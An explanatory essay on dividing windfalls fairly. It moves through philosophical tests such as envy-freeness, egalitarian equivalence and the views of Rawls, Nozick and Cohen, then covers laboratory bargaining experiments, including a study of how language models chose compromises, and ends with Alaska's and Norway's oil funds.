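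Dworkin thought the envy test was not enough on its own. Suppose the castaways could trade all the island's resources for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then divided these into identical shares. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but someone who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain. The auction is meant to prevent this by letting everyone's tastes influence what the lots contain. It may still not settle everything, because two different sets of prices can both pass the envy test, as Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* points out in its teaching notes on Dworkin.

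In any efficient division, at least one person envies nobody. If everyone envied someone, we could start with Ann, go to the person she envies, then to the person that person envies, and so on until we came back to someone we had already visited. Everyone in that loop could take the share of the person they envied. This would be a Pareto improvement, so the original division wasn't efficient.

But a Pareto improvement can also create envy. Suppose a third castaway, Cora, has the same tastes as Ann, and all three start with equal shares. Ben trades with Ann on terms that favor her, then with Cora on terms that favor him. All three are better off than before, but Cora would rather have Ann's share than her own. This can't happen with only two people who like mixtures.

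Thomson reports that when people have to produce what they share, and some are more productive than others, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free. Efficiency may require the best fisher to spend long days at sea. If we pay her enough that she doesn't envy her neighbour's free time, he may envy her income.

### Equivalent shares

In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed an alternative called egalitarian equivalence. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle of goods that each person finds exactly as good as their own share. The division Ann and Ben reach by trading from equal starts qualifies, because each is as happy as they would be with 5.70 coconuts and 5.70 fish. That bundle is used only for comparison, since giving it to both of them would take 11.4 of each food, more than the island has.

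Like the envy test, this test avoids comparing utilities between people. It can also be combined with efficiency in many cases where the envy test can't, including when people differ in productivity. But it is far too permissive if any bundle can be the yardstick. Even the outcome in which Ann started with nine tenths of everything passes, because she and Ben both find their shares as good as 22 coconuts and 0.63 fish, a bundle that Ann likes but Ben would hate. In this example, every division that gives both of them some of each food passes the test for some choice of yardstick.

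One remedy is to require the yardstick to contain goods in the same proportions as the total supply. Here that means equal numbers of coconuts and fish, and the only efficient division that passes is 7.5 and 2.5. With more people, even this version can give results that look unfair. Suppose two of four castaways eat only coconuts, Ben now eats only fish, and Cora likes a coconut exactly as much as a fish. Each coconut eater gets four coconuts, Ben gets four fish, and Cora gets two coconuts and six fish. This division is efficient, and it leaves all four exactly as well off as they would be with four of each food. But Cora has more of everything than Ben does, and Ben would swap with her. An auction with equal clamshells could have given everyone five items of a food they liked.

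Ben has a complaint under the envy test because he prefers Cora's share to his own, but he has none under egalitarian equivalence, since his four fish are as good to him as the bundle used to measure everyone's share. Thomson gives cases in which every efficient, egalitarian-equivalent division leaves someone with less of everything than somebody else, so an efficient division can't always pass both tests.

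### Who has a claim to the island?

Both tests assume that the resources belong to the group and that all its members have equal standing. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* says this explicitly about the raw materials it studies, interpreting their total supply as common property. Many philosophers would dispute that assumption.

The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that a distribution is just if people acquired unowned things fairly and then passed them on by voluntary exchange or gift. In his view, theorists of justice tend to write as though goods had appeared from nowhere, when in fact someone made nearly all of them and people were entitled to them from the start. He granted that if goods fell from heaven like manna and nobody had any special claim to them, people might plausibly agree to a rule that favoured the worst off.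 But he didn't think this was the right model for things people produce.

This reply is a strong objection to treating a country's whole income as a pile to be shared, but a much weaker one to equal claims on an actual windfall, which is about as close to manna as anything gets. Most real windfalls are somewhere in between. An oil field existed before anyone looked for it, but somebody had to find it and drill.

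Nozick also allowed people to take unowned things, as long as this left others no worse off than if the things had stayed unowned. This condition uses the Pareto principle as a constraint, with common use as the baseline, and it gives the others only a little protection. Suppose that while nobody owns the island, Ann and Ben get in each other's way and each gather only two coconuts and two fish. Ann then claims the island, organises the work, and gets ten of each from it. To meet the condition, she must leave Ben a share worth as much to him as two of each, and half a coconut and about 3.2 fish is enough. She keeps the other 9.5 coconuts and 6.8 fish. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why the baseline should be common use, when Ben might have claimed the island first and organised it just as well.

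Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne accept Nozick's view that people own themselves and their labour, but reject his view that natural resources go to whoever claims them first. In the version described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone begins with the same amount of land and all later transactions are voluntary. If Ann then gets rich because she is a better farmer, nobody else has a claim on what she earns. Dworkin would disagree, because he thought people's talents were as much a matter of luck as the land they started with.

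When plots of land differ, dividing them equally requires a way to compare their value. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, discusses the principle that everyone has a claim to an equally valuable share of the world's natural resources, and concedes that it lacks persuasive force until its supporters can say how to value the shares. Market prices are an obvious candidate, but they depend on who already owns what. A coconut trades for one fish when Ann and Ben start as equals, but for 2.33 fish when Ann starts with nine tenths of everything, because Ann, now the richer of the two, prefers coconuts. Dworkin's auction offers a way out of this circularity by using the prices that would emerge if everyone had equal purchasing power. Brown develops a global version of the auction and argues that it can address the valuation problem.

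David Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a fair agreement divides only what people gain by cooperating. Each person first keeps what they could have got by their own efforts without taking advantage of the others. For two people, his rule for dividing the rest gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Suppose Ann could have gathered four of each food alone, Ben could have gathered two, and together they gather ten. They then bargain only over the extra four of each. If they split these equally, Ann has six of each food and Ben has four before they trade. As the table shows, Ben ends up with a share worth 4.82 of each food to him, less than he would get from halving both piles.

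According to Heath, the disagreement behind this example is whether a social contract need only add equal gains from cooperation to whatever people's natural abilities bring them, or must also make up for the unequal abilities themselves. Gauthier took the first view, which seems reasonable when the goods exist because people worked for them, but gives less guidance about a windfall. If crates of food wash up on the beach, either castaway could have carried them all away alone, so there are no separate contributions to set aside, and presumably all the food is open to bargaining.

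John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), took the second view and treated differences in talent as morally arbitrary. Like Sen, he held that efficiency alone could not be a conception of justice, since even serfdom might be efficient. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011) quotes him as saying that a theory of justice had to go "beyond mere efficiency" and pick the just distribution among the efficient ones.

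His answer was the difference principle, under which inequalities in income and wealth must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A fixed pile of goods should then be shared equally, because giving some people more would leave others with less. The principle permits inequality when the size of the pile depends on how we share it.

Critics object to how much priority the difference principle gives to the worst off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a world where seven billion people each live on $366 a year with one where a single person has $365 and everyone else has $80,000. Applied to individuals, the difference principle favours the first. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two worlds, because moving to the richer one would leave one person a dollar worse off. Rawls would have replied that his principle concerns groups in a society with just institutions,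 where such choices don't come up. The example still shows how much the two principles differ.

### Cohen's argument against Rawls

Rawls's theory contains an argument for inequality that many egalitarians have found hard to resist. It starts from an equal distribution, because nobody deserves their talents. But some unequal distribution would make everyone better off, perhaps because higher pay would lead talented people to produce more. On this argument, refusing such a change would be irrational. The political philosopher Brian Barry reconstructed the argument and added that Rawls must mean the most equal of the efficient arrangements from which everyone gains.

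In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, Cohen (1995) argued that the second step undermines the first. He used three distributions, which we can illustrate with numbers.

| | Less talented | Talented |
|---|---|---|
| D1: equal, low output | 5 | 5 |
| D2: unequal, high output | 6 | 10 |
| D3: equal, high output | 8 | 8 |

D2 and D3 are both Pareto improvements on D1. If the talented can produce 16 units in D2, they can usually produce 16 in D3. People who call D3 impossible often mean that the talented would refuse to work as hard for 8 as they would for 10. But the argument started from the premise that nobody deserves more because of their talents, and a talented person who believes that has no good reason to insist on 10. Cohen made an exception for especially unpleasant work, because extra pay for it only makes up for a burden.

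Cohen had a real policy in mind. In 1988, the British chancellor Nigel Lawson cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%, and supporters said that high earners would work harder and everyone would benefit. Cohen asked why the high earners couldn't work just as hard at the old rate. He wanted to know whether they could justify working less at that rate to the people who lose by it, though an economist may find it naive to expect them to behave differently.

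Fisher and McClennen reply that if D3 is feasible, there must also be a distribution D4 that gives the less talented 8 and the talented more than 8, say 9. Because D4 is a Pareto improvement on D3, they argue, it would be irrational to insist on equality even then. This doesn't seem to work as a general argument. D4 requires 17 units of output, and Cohen could ask why the talented wouldn't produce 17 units and share them equally. Once everyone is producing as much as they reasonably can, dividing the output equally is efficient, so no Pareto improvement like D4 is available.

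Barry's reply is more troubling for Cohen. People have a right to choose their own occupation, and a society that respects that right can't make a gifted surgeon operate for the average wage if she would rather garden. Fisher and McClennen report that Barry thought only some mixture of coercion and moral pressure could keep her at work. Cohen answered that she could freely choose to be a surgeon because she cared about equality. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) describe Cohen's wider claim that freedom, equality and Pareto improvement are compatible. That is true if enough talented people share his values. Otherwise we have to give up one of the three, and most governments will give up some equality.

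The philosopher Patrick Shaw raised another difficulty. If justice requires equality, Cohen seems forced to call the change from D1 to D2 a change for the worse, although everyone gains by it. But Cohen could call D2 better than D1 and still unjust, because people could have had D3. The Pareto principle ranks both D2 and D3 above D1, but it doesn't rank them against each other, since the talented prefer D2 and the less talented prefer D3. So the fact that everyone gains is a good reason to leave D1 but not a reason to choose D2 over D3. Eraković, in *G. A. Cohen's Critique of the Pareto Argument in Rawls's Theory*, draws on several of Cohen's critics to conclude, against Cohen, that justice doesn't require equality here.

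### Levelling down

Cohen's case depends on an equal alternative that is also better for everyone, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally short-sighted, and a pair of spectacles that suits only Ann washes ashore. Giving them to her is a Pareto improvement, but it makes the two unequal. They could restore equality by throwing the spectacles into the sea.

The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this in his levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, throwing the spectacles away would make things better in at least one respect, even though it harms Ann and does nothing for Ben. Parfit's own example was blinding the sighted so that they were no better off than the blind. Many people find it absurd to say that anything about that would be good.

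Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion and denies that it is absurd. He argues that the objection relies on the assumption that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, which he thinks we have other reasons to reject. If the cruellest people flourished and the kindest were miserable, many of us would think the mismatch itself was bad, even if changing who flourished would benefit nobody overall. If justice of that kind can matter without being good for anyone, then equality can too. Temkin doesn't recommend blinding anybody, because he also cares about people's wellbeing.

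Temkin's view is therefore compatible with the Pareto principle as a claim about what is better overall, as long as the loss of equality never outweighs somebody's gain. But it is hard to see what would guarantee this. If inequality is bad, a large enough increase in it might outweigh a tiny benefit to someone who is already very well off. Egalitarians must either accept that possibility and reject the Pareto principle in some cases, or explain why a loss of equality can never outweigh a gain.

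Parfit described another view, often called prioritarianism, that avoids the problem. It says that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, Ben's position gives us a strong reason to help him, but no reason to take anything from Ann if that wouldn't help him, so a prioritarian would give Ann the spectacles without regret. It is hard to say how much extra weight the worse off should get. As Williams and Otsuka discuss, absolute priority would require us to impose enormous losses on some people for tiny benefits to others, and with anything less, we have to judge how much is enough.

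Levelling down is also a problem for the envy test when people differ in health as well as in goods. Otsuka argued that anyone who wants to equalise resources should want to remove all envy, including a blind person's envy of someone who can see. Since no amount of money may compensate for blindness, he concluded that removing all envy would lead to "mutually shared misery". Dworkin replied that people should face equal risks, but that the law need not make their lives equal after those risks have turned out differently. He argued that compensation should match the insurance people would have bought if they had been equally wealthy and hadn't known who would go blind. Some envy would remain, but he thought it would be irrational to remove it by making everyone worse off.

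The objection also has less force against egalitarians who think that inequality is unjust only when it results from how people treat each other. They have no reason to regret that the spectacles happen to fit Ann, but they would object if she took nine tenths of the coconuts and fish. The castaways can divide that food in almost any way they like, so they can make their shares more equal by giving more to Ben instead of throwing any into the sea.

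## How people divide money nobody earned: laboratory experiments

Paul, Rita and the castaways are made up, and their stories don't show how people divide real money. Economists have studied this since the 1980s by giving volunteers cash to divide. The Pareto principle rules out few of the volunteers' options, because nearly every division uses up all the cash. They have to choose on some other basis, and the results suggest what it is.

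### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

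Real proposers are much more generous. *Do haves count have-nots' work?* (Ogawa, Takemoto and colleagues, 2009) summarises earlier experiments in which the average offer was 40–50% of the money. The most common offer is generally half, according to Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991). Responders sometimes reject small offers.

Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. Accepting would have given him $8 and her $2, so in terms of money she has rejected a Pareto improvement. But she may prefer both of them getting nothing to that split. If so, accepting isn't a Pareto improvement, just as lowering the trellis wouldn't be one if Ben resented Ana's extra sun enough.

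The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of such preferences in 1999. In this model, a responder who gets x dollars out of 10, with x below 5, has the utility

x − α(10 − 2x),

where 10 − 2x is how far she falls behind the proposer and α is how much she minds. If α is 1, accepting $2 has a utility of 2 − 6 = −4. Refusing has a utility of zero, so she refuses, and she would refuse anything below $3.33. If both players mind falling behind this much, only splits that give each of them at least a third of the money are Pareto improvements on getting nothing.

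Refusing is still wasteful, because both players would prefer $5 each to nothing. The responder can't choose that split, since she can only accept or refuse the offer.

Not every refusal should be excused this way. If we infer people's preferences from whatever they do, nobody can ever reject a Pareto improvement, and the claim that responders don't reject one is true by definition. Someone who refuses $2 in anger and regrets it an hour later arguably did reject one. Her reasons matter too. If she would have accepted the same $8 and $2 from a lottery, she was objecting to how the proposer treated her, and a model based only on the final amounts leaves this out.

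### Giving without being asked

Proposers might make generous offers because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. The dictator game, which economists have used since a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, removes the second motive. One person, the dictator, decides how to divide the money, and the recipient cannot refuse.

Dictators who cared only about money would keep it all. Ogawa and colleagues note that in most experiments dictators give something, though less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. So fear of refusal seems to explain some but not all of the proposers' generosity.

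A dictator who chooses to give away 20% behaves like the people in the earlier example who put a weight of 0.25 on each other's utility. Her gift is therefore a Pareto improvement, even though it costs her money.

### When the dictator has worked for the money

In the standard dictator game, the money is a windfall. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, had dictators earn it first by answering 17 questions from the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools. High scorers got $40 and low scorers got $10. In one version, not even the experimenters could find out what any particular dictator had done.

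Under these conditions, about 95% of dictators gave nothing. The figure was 92% for those with $10 and 97% for those with $40, and nobody gave away more than a fifth of the money. In an earlier experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and others, with the same anonymity but unearned money, about 40% of dictators shared.

Cherry and colleagues argue that once people have a legitimate claim to the money, they bargain in the self-interested way that economic theory predicts. But the dictators may also have thought that keeping the money was fair because they had earned it. A selfish person and a sincere follower of Nozick would both keep all $40, so the experiment doesn't show which motive the dictators had. Either way, people are much more willing to share a windfall than their earnings.

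The recipients in that experiment had done nothing to deserve a share. Ogawa and colleagues used 108 students in Kyoto as dictators to test whether it matters if the recipient works too. Some dictators received 1,200 yen (about $11) in each of three rounds without doing anything. Others earned up to that amount by doing 100 sums in 15 minutes. Some recipients also had to do the sums, but their work earned no money for anyone. The table shows the average share that dictators gave away.

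| | Recipient did nothing | Recipient did the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator received the money as a gift | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Dictator earned the money | 11.1% | 10.1% |

Dictators who had earned their money gave less, whatever the recipient had done. The recipient's work affected how much dictators gave only when the dictator's money was a gift. People apparently use a windfall to reward effort, even effort that produced nothing, but largely disregard someone else's effort when they have worked for the money themselves.

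These groups were small, and the most generous one had usable results from only 18 dictators. Dictators who did badly on the sums had as little as 150 yen to divide, which may have affected the percentages they gave.

### Three ideas of fairness

People who agree that earnings are different from windfalls can still disagree about what someone has earned. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied this in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007) with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student got 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest it in two games with different partners. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Both partners' proceeds went into a shared pot, and each partner proposed how to divide it. At the end, one proposal picked at random took effect.

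Suppose Kari invests 200 kroner and her money quadruples, while Nils invests 100 and his doubles. The pot then contains 1,000 kroner, and three ideas of fairness imply different ways to divide it.

| Idea of fairness | How to divide the pot | Kari gets | Nils gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to what each chose to invest | 667 | 333 |
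| Libertarian | Each keeps what their own investment produced | 800 | 200 |

Only the liberal egalitarian rule rewards merit, because it bases shares on people's choices, not on their luck in the draw. The Pareto principle permits all three divisions.

It is hard to tell which of these ideals a student holds, because most students also want money for themselves. The average offer is no help. Under any of the three ideals, what Kari should offer Nils and what Nils should offer Kari add up to the whole pot, so the average fair offer is always half. Cappelen and colleagues instead looked at how offers varied with each partner's investment and luck. They assumed that a student who considers m to be their own fair share of a pot X would ask for

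m + cX,

where c is higher for students who care more about money relative to fairness. For the student in the middle of the estimated distribution, c was about 0.13. If that student thought it fair to split 1,000 kroner equally, they would want about 630 for themselves. Because students nearly always chose round numbers, they would most likely ask for 650 and offer 350.

The estimates were 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. With so few students, the first two figures could each be off by about 17 percentage points, so we can't say which of those two ideals was more common. It seems clear that the students didn't all share one ideal, because the model fitted their offers much worse when the researchers left out any one of the three ideals.

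Students also differed in how much they cared about fairness. About 35% cared so little that their most common choice was to offer nothing, while another 35% mostly acted on their ideal of fairness. The average offer was 27% of the pot.

The students were greedy, but they don't seem to have picked the ideal that paid them best as an excuse. When the ideals implied different splits, picking the best-paying one would have justified asking for 59% of the pot on average, compared with 50% when all three implied an equal split. Students asked for 73% in the first case and 71% in the second, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

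Cappelen and colleagues think it fairly uncontroversial that people consider an equal split of a windfall fair. That is plausible for two students who know nothing about each other, but less obvious for Paul and Rita, because these experiments didn't tell a dictator that the other player had a hundredth as much in savings.

### The largest sum or the largest product

A dictator has a personal stake in the result, which makes it harder to tell what they think is fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to pick the "best compromise" from three proposals that affected only others. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on the proposals, each of which affected three equally large groups. The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or help people live longer.

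The researchers chose many of the scenarios so that the proposal with the largest sum of gains was not the one with the largest product. In one example, the gains are dollars off the cost of a visit.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

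Proposal 2 has the largest sum and proposal 3 the largest product. Both are efficient, since group A prefers proposal 3 and the others prefer proposal 2.

The participants were Americans who did small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About a fifth of applicants passed the qualifying test, which checked whether they could read the study's charts. One group then saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. A second group saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product filled the largest volume. A third group saw both charts, and a fourth saw neither. The table shows what participants chose when the largest sum and the largest product belonged to different proposals.

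| Chart | Largest product | Largest sum | Remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

People strongly favoured the largest product, even when the chart they saw made the largest sum stand out. The results without charts are less reliable. When one proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, only 42% of people without a chart picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Between 64% and 76% of people with charts picked it.

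This is good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they favour the product. Every gain in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers and equal groups, the two rules clearly disagree only when the choice is between 51 for everyone, which has the higher product, and 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, which has the higher sum. So every disagreement was a version of the choice between proposals 2 and 3. Someone who just wanted the best outcome for the worst-off group would also choose proposal 3.

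Moore and colleagues also used scenarios with gains from 1 to 101, without charts, and again found that people favoured the product over the sum. They report that people also preferred it to the worst-off rule. But a rule that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for inequality agreed with the product, for some penalty sizes, in every scenario they compared. With a penalty weight of 0.3, for example, a proposal's score is 0.7 times the average gain minus 0.3 times the average gap between groups, so proposal 3 scores 35.7 and proposal 2 scores 27.4. The researchers doubt that people multiply numbers in their heads.

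Even someone who wanted to maximise the sum of utilities might choose proposal 3, because the table adds up dollars rather than utilities. If raising a group's saving from $1 to $51 does more than two thirds as much good as raising it from $1 to $101, proposal 3 produces more total utility than proposal 2. If utility is logarithmic in the gains, the proposal with the largest sum of utilities is always the one with the largest product of gains. So the results suggest that people reject adding up dollars or minutes as if each one mattered equally, but they don't show that people reject adding up utilities.

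The two rules rarely gave different answers in the existing data that Moore and colleagues examined. They differed on 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against everyday actions, and on 89 of 12,600 comparisons built from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

### What language models chose

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, replacing the charts with written instructions for the calculations behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the largest product even more often than people did when the two rules disagreed, but it resembled them much less when the rules agreed. In scenarios with gains of 1, 51 and 101, it did better than chance at picking the proposal that was best under both rules only if it had the instructions for the product. It did better than chance on the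 scenarios with more varied numbers.

GPT-4 usually found the proposal with the largest area or volume when asked for it directly, so the difficulty was not simply arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude 3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and smaller models did worse.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems would choose. The results still show a problem with testing a model only on cases where rules disagree. In those cases, GPT-4 seemed to share people's preference for the product, but its answers in the easier cases suggest that it was often doing something else.

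### Small sums and leading questions

The Norwegian students received 447 kroner on average, about $75, and the participants in *Intuitions of Compromise* had no stake in the proposals. When the sum is small, different rules can produce the same split. If Paul and Rita split a single dollar equally, we couldn't tell whether they were following Nash's rule or dividing by two.

The wording and setting also affect how people divide the money. "Best compromise" suggests that everyone should get something, and people might choose differently if asked which proposal does the most good. A survey by the economist Colin Camerer, cited by Ogawa and colleagues, found that giving in dictator games ranged from 13% to 50% of the money. Ogawa and colleagues also cite an experiment in which dictators gave more when recipients could first tell them how much they wanted. Because such details have so large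 an effect, we can't use a single percentage to describe how generous people are with windfalls.

Participants in most of these studies were students, and those in *Intuitions of Compromise* all lived in the United States. *Social preferences across different populations*, a statistical review of ultimatum and dictator games, describes a 1991 study of bargaining in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. The results differed significantly from what purely selfish players would do. But the review found very few studies that compared both games across countries, and those covered only small-scale societies.

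### Does a majority's choice justify a rule?

Moral philosophers often defend a rule by describing a case and reporting what seems right to them. Asking a few hundred other people is a useful check, because a philosopher's reaction may be unusual or may reflect the theory they already hold. If nearly everyone rejects what a rule recommends, its supporters need to explain the disagreement.

But we can't take this result as support for Nash's rule in general. The participants who chose the largest product were looking at gains in dollars, minutes, days or years, while Nash's rule multiplies gains in utility. For Paul and Rita, an equal split gives the largest product of dollar gains, but the largest product of utility gains requires giving Rita nearly two thirds of the money. The survey didn't include a case where the two products lead to different splits, so participants may have favoured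 the rule without knowing its consequences.

A majority can also be hard to identify. In the Norwegian experiment, none of the three ideals had majority support among the students. Suppose the estimated shares are accurate and the students vote on how to divide Kari and Nils's pot, each preferring the division closest to their own ideal. If everyone votes for their favourite, the equal split wins with 43.5%. In pairwise votes, the liberal egalitarian division beats the equal split by 56.5% to 43.5% and the libertarian one by 81.6% to 18.4%. The winner depends on the voting procedure, and the Pareto principle doesn't determine which procedure or division to use.

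Even a clear majority in favor of a rule wouldn't give the minority much reason to think the rule is right. But if the people sharing the money agree beforehand to accept the result of a vote, those who lose are bound by their own agreement, whether or not the majority has chosen well.

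## Oil money in Alaska and Norway

When Alaska's legislature voted on how to share a real windfall, two of the people who stood to get the least sued the state. The money came from oil at Prudhoe Bay, on land the state already owned. The U.S. Supreme Court, which ended the case in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), called the 1967 discovery a windfall. Alaska's entire budget in 1969 was $124 million. In the 1981 fiscal year, the state received $3.7 billion from oil, or $13,632 for each adult resident.

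The oil would eventually run out, so Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must put at least 25% of its mineral income into the fund each year. The legislature may spend what the fund earns, but not the principal.

In 1980 the legislature decided to pay part of the earnings directly to adult residents. Each would get $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since 1959, when it became a state, so someone who had been there throughout would get $1,050 and someone with one year would get $50. The law described the state's natural resources as "belonging to them as Alaskans", which is close to the common ownership that the envy test assumes. But common ownership doesn't settle whether a person who arrived last year owns as much as one who arrived in 1959.

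### The case against paying for past years

The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, argued that the plan denied them equal protection of the law. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state may usually treat groups of people differently if doing so rationally serves a legitimate purpose. Eight of the nine justices voted against Alaska. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for seven of them, held that the plan failed even this lenient test.

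Alaska said it wanted to encourage people to stay. Burger replied that paying people for having lived there during the 21 years before the law did nothing to serve that aim. Newcomers also seemed more likely to leave than established residents, so a state that wanted to keep people would pay newcomers more.

Alaska also said that the plan would encourage careful management of the fund. If residents expected to share equally with a growing population, they might press for quick, risky returns before newcomers diluted their shares. Burger again answered that this couldn't justify paying for past years, but his answer seems weaker here. Suppose 100 residents with 21 years each share a fixed sum with 100 newcomers who have one year each. The newcomers' arrival would halve each older resident's share under equal division, but reduce it by less than 5% under Alaska's plan, because newcomers account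 for only 100 of the 2,200 years. Credit for past years therefore protects residents against dilution, although it may not have made them more patient investors.

The remaining aim was to reward residents for their past contributions, which Burger held was not a legitimate state purpose. He feared that states might then set university fees, taxes or access to government jobs by length of residence.

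Years of residence are also a poor measure of contribution. Burger quoted a state legislator who pointed out that Alaska couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers. Justice William Brennan added that length of residence has very little to do with what someone has done for a state. The Norwegian students who divided their pot in proportion to investment could at least see what each partner had put in.

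Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the plan was unconstitutional, but she thought a state could reasonably reward contributions, for example by paying people according to their years of volunteer work. She objected that the plan gave people who moved to Alaska a permanently lower status than those already there. She relied on a different part of the Constitution, which protects citizens of one state who enter another.

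Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, saw the plan as ordinary economic policy, which courts should normally leave to the states. He thought Alaska had good reason to recognise its long-standing residents, who had put up with unusual hardship and expense before the oil money came. He also noted that the plan stopped nobody from moving to Alaska and that the annual payments would, if anything, attract people.

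This last point resembles the Pareto principle used as a constraint, since a newcomer who gets $50 is better off than one who gets nothing. O'Connor thought it didn't matter if newcomers got something their old state had never offered. In her view, the question was whether Alaska treated them as well as other Alaskans.

### Two residents under two plans

Alaska replaced the plan with an equal dividend, which it still pays. Suppose Ruth has lived in Alaska since 1959 and Sam has lived there for one year. The original plan would have given them a total of $1,100. The table compares that plan with an equal split of the same money and with the current dividend. *2026 PFD Amount* (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, 2026) lists the current dividend as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief.

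| | No dividend | $50 per year of residence | Equal split of the same $1,100 | 2026 dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, since 1959 | $0 | $1,050 | $550 | $1,200 |
| Sam, one year | $0 | $50 | $550 | $1,200 |

A dollar bought far more in 1980 than it does now, so the 2026 figure doesn't mean that Ruth gained from the change.

Both divisions of the $1,100 pay out all of it and leave Ruth and Sam better off than without the oil. Switching from the first to the second costs Ruth $500 and gives Sam $500, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank one above the other. The Supreme Court ruled out the original plan because of how it treated newer residents. The Court didn't require equal dividends, and Alaska could instead have spent the whole amount on schools.

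The equal dividend still excludes the newest arrivals. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For the 2026 payment, that year is 2025, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026). Under the original plan, someone with six months of residence could have received $25. The Court distinguished waiting periods, which are meant to check that people have really settled in a state, from a permanent ranking of residents by when they arrived.

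Equal dividends also don't depend on need. A payment of $1,200 adds 6% to an income of $20,000 and 0.6% to an income of $200,000. If utility is logarithmic in income, the payment raises the poorer person's utility nearly ten times as much. Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend the dividend on new tires or a winter holiday, while others rely on it to cope with the high cost of food and fuel.

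### Norway saves for later generations

Norway pays no such dividend. The government puts all its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global and withdraws money each year to cover the part of its budget that other revenue doesn't. Since 2001, a guideline has linked these withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. If the estimate is right, the government can keep spending this amount without reducing the fund's purchasing power.

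According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the estimate of the fund's real return was 4% in 2001, and the ministry lowered it to 3% from the 2018 budget onwards. Without new oil income, the fund's real value grows each year by about the real return minus the percentage of the fund that the government spends. If the government spends 4% and the real return is 3%, the fund's real value shrinks by about 1% a year.

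The table shows how much the government could spend under each rule if the fund earned 3%. It starts from the fund's value on 30 September 2026, which was 22,014 billion kroner according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3*.

| Years from now | Spending 4% of the fund | Spending 3% of the fund |
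|---|---|---|
| 0 | 881 billion kroner | 660 billion kroner |
| 29 | 658 billion | 660 billion |
| 50 | 533 billion | 660 billion |
| 100 | 322 billion | 660 billion |

All amounts are in 2026 prices. The lower rate gives the government about 220 billion kroner less to spend in the first year, but more from about year 29 on. It therefore favours young and unborn Norwegians over older ones, and neither rate is a Pareto improvement on the other. Spending the whole fund on people alive today could also be efficient, and it would leave later generations no worse off than if Norway had never found oil.

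So far, 3% looks cautious. Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank division that runs the fund, reports in *Key figures* an average real return after costs of 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025. If that continued and the government spent 3% a year, the fund would nearly double in real terms in 50 years, even without new oil income. Later generations would get more from it each year than people do now.

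The IMF describes the aim of the Norwegian system as fairness between generations, but what counts as fair depends on the selection rule. Suppose Norwegians' other income grows by 1% a year, so that they are twice as rich in 70 years. A krone that the government saves at 3% would grow to about 7.9 kroner by then. With logarithmic utility, each of those kroner would be worth half as much to its recipient as a krone is today, so saving would produce about four times as much utility as spending now. A government that maximized the sum of utilities and counted future people equally would save even more than Norway does.

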